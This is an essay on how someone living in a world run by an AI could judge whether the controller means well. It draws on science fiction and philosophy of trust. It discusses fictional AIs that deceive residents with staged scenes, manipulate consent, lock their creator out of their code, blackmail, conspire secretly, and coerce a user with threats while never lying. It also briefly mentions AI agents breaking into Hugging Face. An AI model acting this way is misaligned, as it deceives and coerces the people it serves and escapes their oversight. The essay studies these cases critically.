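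Corcoran has shown that this is possible, but not that it is likely. To show that it is likely, he would need some idea of what share of minds live in boxes, which Bostrom tries to provide with his simulation argument. He also can't learn much about his own keeper. He could guess at the keeper's motives from his own, but he has no reason to think that everyone who keeps minds in boxes does so for the same purpose.

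### The informant from outside

In *The Matrix* (1999), a programmer called Neo learns the truth because somebody tells him. A message on his computer correctly predicts a knock at his door. Later, a stranger called Morpheus offers him a red pill. Neo swallows it and wakes in a pod of fluid. Morpheus's crew pull him out and explain that machines keep most of humanity in a simulated version of 1999. Neo has trouble accepting this, but he comes to believe that the crew's ship is in the real world.

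Neo's evidence doesn't establish that he has left the simulation. The predicted knock shows that whoever sent the message could influence or foresee events around him, and the machines could do both better than Morpheus. The pod, the ship and the crew could be another simulated scene, like the street that Lem's phantomatic customer walks into.

The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) would have a motive to fake an escape. One of their agents says that the first simulation, a world without suffering, failed because people wouldn't accept it. If some prisoners can't accept an ordinary city either, the machines might build them another simulation in which they have escaped and joined a rebellion. *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003) comes close to this, with a real escape that still serves the machines' purposes. A program called the Architect tells Neo that the machines have allowed for the rebels all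 along and that his own role is part of their system of control.

Viewers have better evidence than Neo that the rebellion is real because they see scenes that he doesn't. In one, a crew member secretly meets an agent in a restaurant and agrees to betray Morpheus in return for a comfortable life inside the simulation. If the machines were staging the rebellion for Neo, they would have no need to perform a scene that he can't watch.

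Neo also has no secret signal like the one Mara could have arranged with her sister. He had been in the pod since birth, so before he woke he had never met anyone outside to arrange one with.

### Antidotes that may be drugs

In Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), the protagonist, Tichy, discovers the deception through a chemical rather than an informant. He shelters in a sewer beneath his hotel when the authorities use hallucinogens against an uprising. After several false awakenings, he finds himself in 2039, in a prosperous society where people take drugs for every mood. A professor gives him an antidote to sniff that counteracts hidden drugs in the air. Their splendid restaurant then appears as a concrete bunker, and his dinner as gruel. Stronger antidotes later reveal an even more miserable world.

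Tichy assumes that each uglier scene is closer to the truth. He has some reason to, since what people hide is usually bad, as when a restaurant doesn't display its low hygiene score. But the antidote is also a drug that acts on his brain, and he can't check what it shows him against anything else. A controller that knew how people reason could place an ugly illusion beneath a pleasant one, and most residents would stop looking once they found it. In the end Tichy finds himself back in the sewer, where he has hallucinated the entire future, including the bunker.

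In Dick's *Ubik* (1969), Joe Chip and his colleagues survive a bomb that seems to kill their employer, Glen Runciter. Afterwards their cigarettes are stale, machines turn into older models, and Runciter's face appears on their money. According to one message, Runciter is alive and they are dead, but another is presented as a recording he made before he died. Chip eventually reasons that the bomb killed the whole group, and that they are in "half-life", a frozen state in which the dead keep some consciousness. Runciter could then be the survivor, trying to reach them from outside.

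This explains a great deal, and Runciter confirms it, but Chip still doesn't know who is killing his friends. He accuses a colleague, Pat Conley, and she confesses. The real culprit is Jory, another half-lifer, who maintains their whole world and consumes the people in it. Chip is right about where he is, but Pat's confession supports his false belief about who is in charge. Mara could make the same mistake if one of her neighbours claimed to be the controller.

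In the last chapter of *Ubik*, Dick makes the reader unsure too. Runciter, who has seemed safe among the living, finds Chip's face on his coins. Chip had inferred from the same sort of sign that he was the one inside the controlled world.

### The arrival that nobody can prove

Dick's "I Hope I Shall Arrive Soon" is about a controller that means well. It first appeared in *Playboy* in December 1980 as "Frozen Journey", according to the site Philip K. Dick Fans. Victor Kemmings is travelling to a colony planet in cryonic suspension when the equipment fails. His mind wakes up but his body remains frozen, and the ship's AI cannot repair the fault or wake his body. Ten years with nothing to experience would drive him mad, so the ship replays his memories to him.

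The World Dick Made's *I Hope I Shall Arrive Soon* recounts that the first scene takes him back to his marriage to Martine, but his mind rejects it. The ship then tries his childhood and reaches the day he helped his cat kill a bird. His guilt about this spoils every scene that follows. When the ship asks what he wants most, he says he wants the journey to be over, so the ship simulates his arrival on the planet. He sees through it, and the ship tries again many times. When the ship really lands, it has arranged for Martine to meet him, but he thinks that she and the planet are another scene.

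Even if Kemmings could read the ship's intentions perfectly and see that it wanted to keep him sane, he would not know whether he had landed, because the ship had staged arrivals to comfort him. Each staged arrival made the real one harder for him to believe.

Suppose the ship stages one arrival a month for ten years, and Kemmings can neither keep count nor tell the scenes apart. He will experience 120 false arrivals and one real one, so the chance that any particular arrival is real is 1 in 121. If the ship had never staged an arrival, he would have had little reason to question the real one.

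Kemmings might look for faults, since the false scenes tend to fall apart. Suppose that 95 per cent of false arrivals show an obvious fault on the first day. The real planet should show none, but ten years of looking for faults have made him so suspicious that he would imagine one there half the time. A day on which he sees no faults is then ten times as likely on the planet as in a false scene (0.5 ÷ 0.05). That raises his confidence that he has landed to only about 8 per cent, so his disbelief on the first day is reasonable.

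His doubt wouldn't have to last for ever. If each false arrival had an even chance of collapsing in any given week, and the real planet never seemed to collapse, every quiet week would double the odds that he had landed. Starting from a probability of 1 in 121, he would pass 50 per cent after seven weeks and 99 per cent after fourteen. But this only works if the ship can't keep its illusions stable. A more capable AI could keep a false planet intact for years, so quiet weeks would not be evidence that he had landed. His own guilt might also make the real planet seem to crumble, and then he would never recover.

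Martine can't help him either. The ship presumably hopes that a person he loved will convince him, but she was in the first scene. Anything the ship uses to comfort him during the journey can't prove at the end that he has arrived, so the ship would have had to hold something back. For instance, it could have promised at the outset that a blue lamp would hang over the door at the real landing and in no other scene. But in the worst year of the journey, Kemmings would beg to see the lamp. A ship willing to deceive him whenever that seemed kinder would probably show it to him, so he couldn't have relied on the promise even at the start.

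A similar kindness could cut Mara off from her sister. Suppose the sister falls ill and can't write for a year, and the controller spares Mara the worry by writing twelve cheerful letters in the sister's name. Mara later finds out. When her sister recovers and writes to say so, the real letter looks just like the forgeries. The controller may apologise and swear that this one is real, but it would have said the same about the other twelve. Mara may forgive the controller completely, because she understands why it lied, and still have no way of knowing whether her sister is alive.

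Both websites treat Kemmings's last landing as real, and most of the story's force depends on that. The text also allows a bleaker reading, in which he never arrives and his failing mind invents the ship's thoughts and plans.

### The document that the resident cannot read

qntm's 2021 short story *Lena* is written as an encyclopedia article about a computer file, the scanned brain of a neurology graduate called Miguel Acevedo, and it has no scene in which a copy of him discovers that its world is controlled. The scan, made in 2031, was the first that would run without quickly crashing. By the time of the article, between 6.5 and 10 million copies are running at any moment, many of them doing office or factory work. Human operators control the copies, and the article explains how they get a copy to cooperate.

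The operators tell each new copy of Acevedo that it is the second quarter of 2033, a date they found by trial and error. If they say 2031 or 2032, the copy becomes suspicious because its surroundings are too good for that year. A date in the 2040s leads to difficult questions about politics and society, and one after 2100 causes disbelief or alarm. Acevedo died in 2073, but when the operators have to reveal the true year, they generally say that he is alive and enjoying his retirement.

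The operators' deception works because the copy draws sensible conclusions from a false premise. It knows when the scan took place, accepts the date it is told, and infers that it is in the busy early years of brain research, so it is eager to help. Its suspicion about 2031 is also well reasoned, but it helps the operators more than the copy. They only have to tell the next copy a later date, without making the surroundings worse, and no copy remembers what an earlier one noticed.

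The article reveals one possible weakness. By 2075 Acevedo's English and Spanish sound slightly old-fashioned, and his instructors often have to reword what they tell him. A copy that believed it was 2033 could notice that the language had changed more than it would in two years. To prevent this, the operators would need instructors who spoke as people did in 2031, whereas Mara's controller could easily imitate the speech of any period.

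The article gives the reader everything the copy would need to correct its mistake, but the copy never sees it. If a copy did find it, it would have fairly good reason to believe the article, because the operators gain nothing from telling a worker that they are exploiting millions of copies of him, though they might be running an experiment on how he reacts.

### The narrator's word

In fiction, a narrator's plain statement is true unless the author later takes it back, as Lem does when he returns Tichy to the sewer. Readers of Pohl's story therefore don't ask how its narrator knows that Burckhardt has woken on 15 June again. Most of Dick's readers accept the landing because he tells them what the ship is planning. If they had only Kemmings's experiences to go on, they would be as unsure as he is.

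A plot about discovering control also needs a controller that makes mistakes, so many fictional controllers leave a cellar unfinished or build a road that ends abruptly. Even in Tylerton, the story shows only two of 21,000 residents noticing anything. Fiction is therefore a poor guide to how often people detect that their world is controlled, because it focuses on residents like Burckhardt and Swanson rather than the rest of the town.

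Mara has no narrator to confirm what the controller intends. If she read in a novel from the town library that the controller loved her and had never lied to her, she would be reading a book that the controller had put there.

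## How fiction portrays an AI that rules for people's good

Burckhardt and Neo have to find out that something controls their world. In some stories, the characters already know this, as Mara does. They know which AI governs them, and often what rule it follows, but not what it will do to them by following that rule.

### Prime Intellect and the Three Laws

In Williams's 1994 novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer scientist called Lawrence builds an AI that obeys the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. The AI may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless doing so would break the first law, and protect itself unless doing so would break either of the others.

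The AI, Prime Intellect, discovers how to move and reshape matter at a distance. Lawrence hurriedly tries to add three prohibitions. Prime Intellect accepts bans on altering people without their permission and on interpreting their minds to predict what they will do. It rejects the third, a ban on using technology to manipulate a person's environment without permission, because that ban conflicts with the First Law.

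In a nearby hospital, Prime Intellect has found Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and whose heart has just stopped after a morphine overdose. She can't consent to anything, and an AI that must not let her die can't promise to leave her surroundings alone. It restarts her heart, then removes the morphine and her tumours. The ban on altering people doesn't prevent this, apparently because Lawrence ranked it below the ban on causing a death.

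Prime Intellect then learns from a medical encyclopaedia that Caroline is dying of old age and that everyone else will eventually die too. It rebuilds the universe so that nobody can die and people can have almost anything they ask for. The novel calls this the Change. Williams writes in the jacket copy that Lawrence had not realised how much harm his creation could perceive, or what it might have to do to prevent it.

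Even if Mara's controller were proven never to let a resident come to harm, it could act against her interests. If it counted grief as harm, it might have to edit her memory when a friend died.

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, most people are glad to be rid of pain and death, but Caroline hates the new world. She summons gravity or a keyboard by asking and dismisses it when she has finished. Her main pursuit is a sport in which people die painfully, under contracts that stop Prime Intellect from rescuing them until the moment of death. She believes that people need something to struggle against, and Prime Intellect's nearly six hundred years of sincere obedience have left her without it.

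### What Lawrence can see

Lawrence has better access to the AI's mind than any real inspector. Williams has Prime Intellect display its network of concepts to him as stars in the night sky, and he can call up a number for any act it might take:

action potential = impact under a law of acting ÷ impact of not acting

Prime Intellect has to act if an action's potential falls below 1. The readings are accurate, but Lawrence can't change anything because the AI locked him out while it was treating Caroline. It won't tell him how it rewrote its own program during the Change. He once tricked it into displaying the action potential for showing him the new code, which was 1.065, so it only narrowly prefers to keep the code secret. After watching for six centuries, he still doesn't know whether the system is stable.

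Other residents know much less. To talk to Lawrence, they have to complete a dangerous challenge on his private planet. About 300,000 people have tried over nearly two hundred years. Only eight reached him before Caroline, and five of those just wanted to beat the challenge.

Caroline confronts Lawrence about aliens. Prime Intellect has frozen about four hundred inhabited worlds because their people might one day threaten humans, and Lawrence had defined "human" in a way that left aliens out. The definition is also failing for humans, some of whom have become animals or given up their bodies. As a result, Prime Intellect now seems to count as human anything that began in a human body and still has desires for it to satisfy. Caroline points out that this is circular, because Prime Intellect's laws require it to serve humans and it identifies humans as those it serves.

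The hardest cases are residents who had the AI stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and now do nothing else. Lawrence had forbidden it to interpret minds, but these people told it exactly which neurons to stimulate, so the ban didn't apply. Caroline argues that they are no longer human, and that everyone will end up like them given enough time. Lawrence's screen shows how her argument affects the action potential for reversing the Change.

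| What Prime Intellect hears | Action potential afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4.6 |
| Caroline says that she has not considered herself human since the Change | 3.8 |
| She says that some people can never be human again | 3.2 |
| She says that more people will fall into the same trap, and that it will have to help them | 2.8 |
| She says that eventually everybody will | 1.4 |
| She concludes that the Change will cause more deaths than it prevented | 1.12 |
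| Lawrence says that he agrees | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks it to start stimulating his own pleasure centre | 0.999 |

Caroline's argument overlooks that the chance of a resident choosing endless pleasure might fall over time, because the people most tempted by it would tend to choose it first. If the chance stayed at 1 per cent per century, half the residents would have chosen it after about 7,000 years, and almost everybody after 100,000. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every century, about 98 per cent would never choose it. Prime Intellect means well but reasons badly. It doesn't ask which case is true, and Caroline persuades it to end the world it made.

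In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Caroline and Lawrence wake up naked on an empty Earth. Lawrence complains that the AI has undone the Change but also erased about ten thousand years of civilisation.

Readers know that Prime Intellect is sincere because the narrator reports its thoughts as it tries to save Caroline. Williams later cast doubt on the ending. He suggests in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity* that Lawrence and Caroline may still be inside the AI's world, and that it may have built the empty Earth because it had learned that people don't always ask for what they need. He explained in *So what happend to the Transmigration?* that his planned sequel would start from that assumption. On this reading, Prime Intellect still wants to help them but is now deceiving them.

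Williams blames the disaster partly on the laws, which don't separate the AI's ultimate purpose from its current task and treat people's immediate desires as its goals. He also blames Lawrence, who could have tried to cut the power on the first day but couldn't bring himself to do it.

### Consent in Friendship Is Optimal

Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) is fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony*. According to the storytelling wiki TV Tropes, a toy company commissions an online game set in the cartoon's world, and a programmer called Hanna builds CelestAI, an AI version of that world's ruler, Princess Celestia. CelestAI's only drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". She can do this best for people who live in the game, so she offers to upload them, but she may only upload those who agree.

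She keeps to this rule and still persuades nearly everyone to upload. TV Tropes observes that she understands people so well, and has so much influence over events, that she could get almost anyone to agree, however reluctant. Its example is Lars, who works at Hanna's company. CelestAI can tell the company's staff only what she believes to be true, but she chooses which truths to tell them and changes the circumstances in which they decide. She doesn't regard this as coercion, because people still make their own choices. Each upload also makes life worse for those who stay. Once a town's doctors and engineers have left, people who would otherwise have stayed may decide to leave too.

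Consent normally protects people because they tend to refuse what is bad for them. Suppose a human salesman offers a treatment that would be good for half of his customers. If 60 per cent of those it would help say yes, and only 10 per cent of the others do, a customer who says yes has an 86 per cent chance of benefiting. If CelestAI made the same offer and persuaded 99 per cent of those it would help and 98 per cent of the others, the chance would be barely above 50 per cent. Because almost everyone would consent, their consent would be almost no evidence that the treatment was good for them.

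A stricter consent procedure wouldn't show that a person understands what they have agreed to. In Jamie Wahls's *Utopia, LOL?* (Strange Horizons, 2017), an AI called Allocator invites a man to enter a simulation. He answers "I suppose so" and then "Yeah", but Allocator can't infer consent and insists on the word "Yes". He says it, though the narrator remarks that nobody listens to contracts any more.

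After people enter the game, CelestAI adapts their minds so that they enjoy being ponies. She promises that everything will be consensual, but a resident's happiness after this change is weak evidence that the person who entered would have approved of it. Readers of the story have argued over which changes would be acceptable. One thought an AI may change what people want by telling them facts, offering new moral arguments or pointing out conflicts between their desires. The same reader thought it should not hum a tune that exploits a fault in the brain to overwrite a desire, because the resulting person would no longer be a continuation of the earlier one.

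Another reader replied that a powerful enough AI wouldn't need the tune. It could change a person's desires in small steps, as a word ladder turns "cold" into "warm" through "cord", "card" and "ward". Nobody's desires are perfectly consistent, so the AI could always find a conflict to point out, and each change would look like ordinary persuasion. If Mara accepted any change that kept 99 per cent of her remaining original preferences, then in 70 steps she could lose more than half of the preferences she started with. She could protect herself by comparing each proposal with what she wanted on the day she arrived. But the same reader noticed that this rule would push her towards never changing at all, over what may be a very long life.

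They also disagreed about Lars, who wants little from his new life beyond simple pleasures. One thought that a good AI would have led him to something better. The other answered that perhaps no fact or argument would make Lars want a different life, and that he had no duty to improve.

CelestAI's residents can see that she asks before she acts and that they are happy, but not what she arranged beforehand to get their agreement. Iceman shows readers her reasoning in some chapters, so they know that she really wants to satisfy people's values and that she treats each refusal as a problem to solve.

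### Utopia or catastrophe

Even with this knowledge, readers disagree about the ending. TV Tropes reports that some people needed to be told the story was meant as cosmic horror rather than wish fulfilment. The site also raises the question of what happened to inhabited planets when CelestAI harvested their resources. Like Prime Intellect, she serves only those her makers taught her to serve.

One reader who called the story a utopia said he would choose its world over the present one, because it keeps most of what he values and its people seem satisfied. *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a blog post that shares the story's title, calls parts of the story horrifying, especially that CelestAI creates new minds to satisfy other people's values without first checking whether those values are sane or ethical. But it also argues that humanity was absurdly lucky, since most attempts to build such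 an AI would go much worse. It favors a similar AI with tighter rules on consent.

These readers disagree less than they seem to, because they are comparing CelestAI's world with different alternatives. It may be better than the present world, and far better than extinction, but still much worse than what a slightly different rule would have produced. Readers who think uploading kills the original person disagree more deeply with the others, since in their view almost nobody survives to benefit from CelestAI's world.

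### An honest AI that makes threats

One reader who thought the story dystopian replied on LessWrong with a short dialogue about an AI meant to be safer than CelestAI. This new AI aims to maximise expected human happiness, but it can't tell even a white lie, it obeys explicit commands, and it may not touch a person in the physical world without their permission.

The user, B, has agreed to an upload but balks when he hears that the process will destroy his brain. The AI scans him harmlessly instead, and a week later it shows him his copy living in bliss. It then says it will kill him and use his atoms to make the copy even happier. B reminds the AI that it can't touch him, and it accepts this. But it mentions that B's neighbour killed his own wife to provide for their copies, and that no jury would have found the neighbour guilty.

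B orders the AI to stop trying to persuade him, and it accepts this too. It asks only to make a prediction. It explains that a new AI came into existence inside the simulation a second before his order. It predicts that, if and only if B agrees to die, the new AI has refrained from creating a world where his copies can be hurt. The first AI adds that all the copies gave in.

The AI has told no lies and disobeyed no order, so B could have tested its honesty and obedience for years and found nothing wrong. Its honesty even makes the threat worse. If a known liar threatened B's copies, he could hope it was bluffing. But people have to take threats seriously from an AI that never lies, for the same reason they can believe its promises.

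Its aim doesn't rule out threats either. Suppose B's death would add a net 100 units of happiness, hurting his copies would subtract 1,000, and he is 99 per cent likely to give in. The threat has an expected gain of 99 units and an expected loss of 10, so an AI that counts only expected happiness will make it.

A natural objection is that an AI like this isn't friendly or aligned, so the dialogue shows nothing about one that is. Its author conceded that readers would conclude by the end that the AI wasn't friendly, and that B would too in hindsight. But he couldn't see how the AI could have served B properly, because B's wishes conflict. The earlier B signed up for the upload, the present B wants to live, and the copy wants the present B's atoms. One of the author's friends accepted the outcome and said a person could consistently prefer not to go on living in the physical world after an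 upload, because doing so would waste resources.

Other commenters argued about whether the copy was B. One said that uploading only creates a new person and leaves the original with his problems. If so, B has no selfish reason to die for his copy. Another thought that a destructive upload was like falling asleep and waking up, and that the problem was keeping the original alive. Neither view fully removes the threat, because B might refuse to let even a stranger suffer, and an AI that can't threaten his copies could threaten someone else he cares about.

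The first objection is right about the word "aligned", but B had no test for alignment. He checked for honesty and obedience, which he could observe, and took them as signs of goodwill. He also never thought to ask the AI, which was honest, whether it would ever threaten him.

### The Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, give the most favourable picture of life under AIs. The Culture is a civilisation of humans and machines spread across much of the galaxy. AIs called Minds run its ships and huge artificial habitats. The Minds are so much more capable than the humans that they could easily dominate them, but people do more or less as they please.

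The Minds have no equivalent of Asimov's laws. In his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks explained that the Culture has no real legal code and relies on manners. By custom, for instance, a Mind doesn't read people's thoughts without permission, although it could. In *Excession* (1996), a ship called the *Grey Area* breaks this custom to identify people guilty of atrocities, and the other Minds shun it and give it an obscene nickname.

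The Culture's inhabitants have several reasons to trust the Minds. The Minds have treated them well for thousands of years, although this record can't rule out a Mind that has bad intentions but never acts on them. People are free to leave, as a whole faction did when the Culture went to war, and they can see how other civilisations live. The Minds also have little reason to pretend to care about people, because they don't need human labour or consent. A Mind that privately disliked people might still treat them well to keep the respect of other Minds, which would protect people as long as most other Minds cared about them.

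However, Banks doesn't make the Minds honest. In *Excession*, several of them conspire to provoke a war against a cruel species because they think defeating it would do good. Other Minds uncover the plot, but most of the humans never hear of it. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone, one of the Culture's smaller AIs, blackmails Gurgeh, a champion game player, who then agrees to a mission that helps bring down an empire. The last lines reveal that the narrator, a seemingly different drone that accompanied him on the mission, was the blackmailer, which Gurgeh never finds out.

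Readers can therefore judge the Minds on evidence that the inhabitants lack, including the messages that Minds send one another. Banks also gives the opposing case through the hero of the first novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), who fights against the Culture because he thinks its people have surrendered to their machines. The later books mostly suggest that he was wrong, but they do this by showing readers the Minds' motives. If Gurgeh wanted to check those motives, he would have only the Minds' good record and the word of his friends, some of whom are drones.

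### What a story can be evidence for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, warned against treating stories as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he raised the subject of advanced AI, people often cited *The Matrix* or the *Terminator* films as if they were past cases to learn from. But authors choose events because they make a good story, so a film about an AI that turns on people doesn't make such an AI any more likely. A novel in which a kind AI looked after everyone and nothing went wrong would be dull, and even Banks set much of the action in his novels at the edges of the Culture or beyond.

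He also pointed out that stories can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one. He illustrated this with a parody in which a man enters an alien spacecraft and glances right and then left, or left and then right. The details that make a story vivid also make it less probable. If a plot needs six developments, and each has an even chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all six is 1 in 64.

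The philosopher Catherine Elgin argued in *Fiction as Thought Experiment* (2014) that novels can teach readers in the same way that experiments teach scientists. Scientists learn from imagined experiments and from laboratory conditions that rarely occur in nature, because both isolate something that ordinary life obscures. A reader who has noticed something in a story can then recognise it elsewhere.

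Both can be right, because they are talking about different kinds of claim. One coherent counterexample, even one Williams made up, is enough to refute the belief that an AI that sincerely tries to prevent harm must produce a world its residents would want. Readers can check each step for themselves. For example, a duty to prevent all harm conflicts with a ban on interfering in people's surroundings, and would do so in any world. But readers would have to study real developers to learn how often developers would write such a rule or fail to notice the conflict.

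A story can also fail as a thought experiment if its premises are too far from the systems people are building. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) objects that no existing AI resembles CelestAI, because nobody gives an AI a single formal goal to maximise. It adds that no existing system is an agent. That second point is now out of date, since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The first has held up better, because developers still shape a language model's behaviour through training rather than writing its goal down in one line. However CelestAI works inside, the story's point about consent applies to any AI that is persuasive enough and is trying to get people to agree.

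## When it is reasonable to trust without proof

Most people in Banks's Culture live contentedly among Minds whose motives they can't check, and few readers would call them foolish. People trust surgeons, pilots and strangers in the street on much less than proof. It may be just as reasonable for Mara to trust the controller. But philosophers use "trust" for several attitudes, some of which suit her situation better than others.

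### Trust and reliance

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trusting people from relying on them. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not let down, because they were relying on his habits rather than his goodwill. Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". If somebody has poisoned food in the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying there, but they now rely on a security guard to deter poisoners and no longer trust the people around them.

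Mara is vulnerable to the controller, but it is harder to say whether she has accepted this, because she can't change it. In her later lectures, published as *Trust*, Baier says that people who trust are willing to be, or to remain, in another's power. Mara could therefore ask herself whether she would stay in the town if a safe host elsewhere offered to take her.

Baier also thinks that people usually trust someone with a particular thing and leave them some discretion about how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has betrayed the parents' trust, even if she meant well, because they asked her to look after the child, not to decorate. Mara might similarly trust the controller with her roof but not with her memories. Discretion also makes ill will harder to detect. A plumber who does a bad job on purpose can call it an honest mistake, keep the customer's trust and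 do it again.

Philosophers before Baier had mostly written about agreements between adults of roughly equal power. She pays more attention to infants, who depend completely on their parents and normally trust them until something destroys that trust. Mara's position is closer to an infant's, but parents are also vulnerable to their children, especially as the parents grow old. Baier contrasts this with trust in God, whom believers cannot injure, and the controller is more like God in that respect.

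According to Baier, the best reason to think that someone will look after what you care about is that they care about it too, and the best reason to think that they do is that they love you. This doesn't help Mara much, since she is trying to find out whether the controller cares about her. But Baier also sets a minimum for reasonable trust, that you have no good grounds to expect ill will or indifference. Mara may already meet it, since she has seen no sign of either in six years, though she knows that an indifferent controller could have treated her the same way.

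In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin held instead that you have reason to trust people when their interests include yours, typically because they want the relationship to continue. A grocer who hopes to keep selling you bread for years has a reason to make sure it is safe. Baier would call much of this reliance. Hardin's account is easier for Mara to apply, because she only has to work out what the controller needs from her, not how it feels about her. The account would fit best if her sister paid the owners a yearly fee and had some independent way of knowing how Mara was. But the controller's reason to treat Mara well would last only as long as the fee was paid, and if it needs nothing from her, she has no reason to trust it on Hardin's account.

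In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a kind of trust in which we rely on something without asking whether it will work. This trust needn't involve any view about motives. An experienced climber trusts her rope and thinks only about the climb, while a beginner who silently reassures himself about the same rope relies on it but doesn't yet trust it. People also trust the ground this way, and some earthquake survivors say that it betrayed them. Someone with this attitude accepts that the thing will work and tends to dismiss doubts about it unless she has a strong reason to reconsider.

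Nguyen considers this a sensible strategy for people with limited attention, but he wrote in the New Statesman (2021) that trust opens unprotected pipelines into the mind that are "enormously efficient – and dangerous".

People in an ordinary town can trust the pavement without trusting the mayor. This is harder for Mara, because the controller computes the pavement. Whenever she crosses the road without testing it, she trusts the controller in Nguyen's sense, even if she doubts its motives at other times. Her trust and her doubt are consistent. Nguyen gives the example of a scientist who studies how often memory fails but never questions her own memory of breakfast. Similarly, Mara can question the controller's plans in general and still walk to the market without questioning the pavement.

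### Whether anyone can trust an AI

Following Baier, many philosophers think that people can trust only agents. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. She counts firms and government bodies as agents, so her rule would allow trust in an AI with a will of its own. On a stricter view, only conscious beings can show goodwill or deserve resentment, so Mara couldn't trust a controller that feels nothing.

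Other accounts of trust don't require goodwill. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill. Katherine Hawley held that trusting someone means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. A controller could perhaps make and keep commitments to Mara even if it had no feelings about her.

Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, argues that trust comes before any judgment about who deserves it. Her argument starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes *On Certainty*. A child has to accept what adults tell her before she can learn a language or find out what counts as evidence. People can have this trust towards their own senses, textbooks and tools as well as other people. Coliva thinks philosophers were wrong to start with trust between people, because they built goodwill, commitment and resentment into the definition and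 so excluded everything that isn't human, including AI.

Coliva also thinks feeling betrayed is a poor test of trust. If she trusts her daughter to boil water for the pasta and comes home to a cold pan, she won't feel betrayed. And a demanding parent may feel betrayed by a child's bad marks without ever having trusted the child to get good ones. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, agrees that people really trust inanimate objects.

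Coliva's account fits the way people talk, but it doesn't show that Mara should trust her controller. Coliva allows that when the stakes are very high, it may be wise to start with neither trust nor distrust. She also disagrees with Nguyen's claim that people can rely on things they don't trust. Coliva would say that someone who has to drive a car she knows is faulty is knowingly running a risk, not relying on the car. Mara is in much the same position on the days when she suspects the worst.

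The dispute matters to Mara mainly because it affects what evidence she should look for. A long record of working properly is enough reason to rely on a lift, but the controller can choose when to fail, so she needs evidence about its aims. She needs it whether or not the controller is conscious, and whatever philosophers call her attitude to it.

### Assumptions that need no evidence

Some assumptions may need no evidence, because nobody could look for evidence without making them. The philosopher Crispin Wright develops this idea in his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004).

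Suppose you count the books on a shelf and get 26. You have assumed that your eyes and memory were working and that no books appeared or vanished as you counted. You could have your eyes tested, but you would then have to trust them to read the optician's report. A sceptic concludes that you have no right to believe there are 26 books. Wright replies that the sceptic has shown only that you can't get evidence for every assumption, and that you may still have a right to make assumptions without it. He calls such a right an *entitlement* and describes it as "rational trust".

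In Wright's terms, an assumption is a *presupposition* of an inquiry if doubting it would commit you to doubting that the inquiry is any good. You are entitled to a presupposition if it meets two conditions:

- You have no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
- Any attempt to justify it would rest on further assumptions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

The second condition excludes superstition. A man who picks racehorses by rolling dice presupposes that the method works. He isn't entitled to assume this, because he could check the dice against the race results using his eyes and memory, which were more trustworthy than the dice to begin with.

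Mara is probably entitled to trust her reasoning while she does a sum, because any check on her reasoning would use it again. But she could lose that entitlement more easily than most people, because she knows of an AI that could tamper with her thinking, and somebody with an ordinary brain has no particular reason to worry about that. The AI's ability to tamper isn't evidence that it does, so the first condition may still hold, but with even a little evidence of tampering it would no longer hold.

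The controller's goodwill is different, because Mara's everyday inquiries don't presuppose it. When she counts 26 books in the town library, her answer will be right even if a hostile controller put them there. She presupposes only that nothing is interfering with her counting. A controller with terrible plans might not interfere, perhaps because the plans require her to think clearly.

Mara can also look for evidence of goodwill without assuming it. If her sister sent the prime factors that signal the inspectors were satisfied, Mara could check them using her memory and arithmetic, which she has to trust anyway. Assuming the controller is good is therefore more like assuming the dice work than assuming her eyes work.

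Wright accepts that this kind of entitlement covers whether people's faculties are working, but not what exists. It doesn't entitle anyone to assume that other minds exist, so Mara can't use it to settle whether her neighbours have minds.

*On Epistemic Alchemy* raises the objection that an entitlement to accept something turns too easily into a justification for believing it. For example, suppose Mara takes it for granted that her memory is sound, remembers the controller treating her kindly for six years, and concludes that it is good. She then reasons that a good controller wouldn't alter her memory. She now seems to have evidence that her memory is sound, although she began by assuming it.

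Pedersen (2009) asks whether trust of this kind is rational because it serves the pursuit of truth. He rejects two defences of it. One is that trusting is the dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as the alternatives whatever the facts are. Someone might still use that defence to advise Mara on how to live, even if it doesn't show what is true.

### Acting as if the controller is good

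In an example Wright uses, Robinson Crusoe is starving on an island where the only food is strange, brightly coloured fruit. He has no reason to believe it's safe. But he will die if he doesn't eat, and he considers poisoning no worse than starvation, so he should eat the fruit. Similar reasoning seems to apply to Mara.

| What Mara does | If the controller is good | If it is hostile and has total power |
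|---|---|---|
| Lives as if it is good | She has a happy life | It does whatever it had planned |
| Lives as if it is hostile | Suspicion spoils her life | It does whatever it had planned |

The two outcomes in the last column are the same, so she should choose by comparing the outcomes in the middle column. Within its assumptions, this argument is sound even if she thinks the last column is much more likely. If she were 99 per cent sure that the controller was hostile and that nothing she did could affect it, her choice would still matter only in the remaining 1 per cent of cases.

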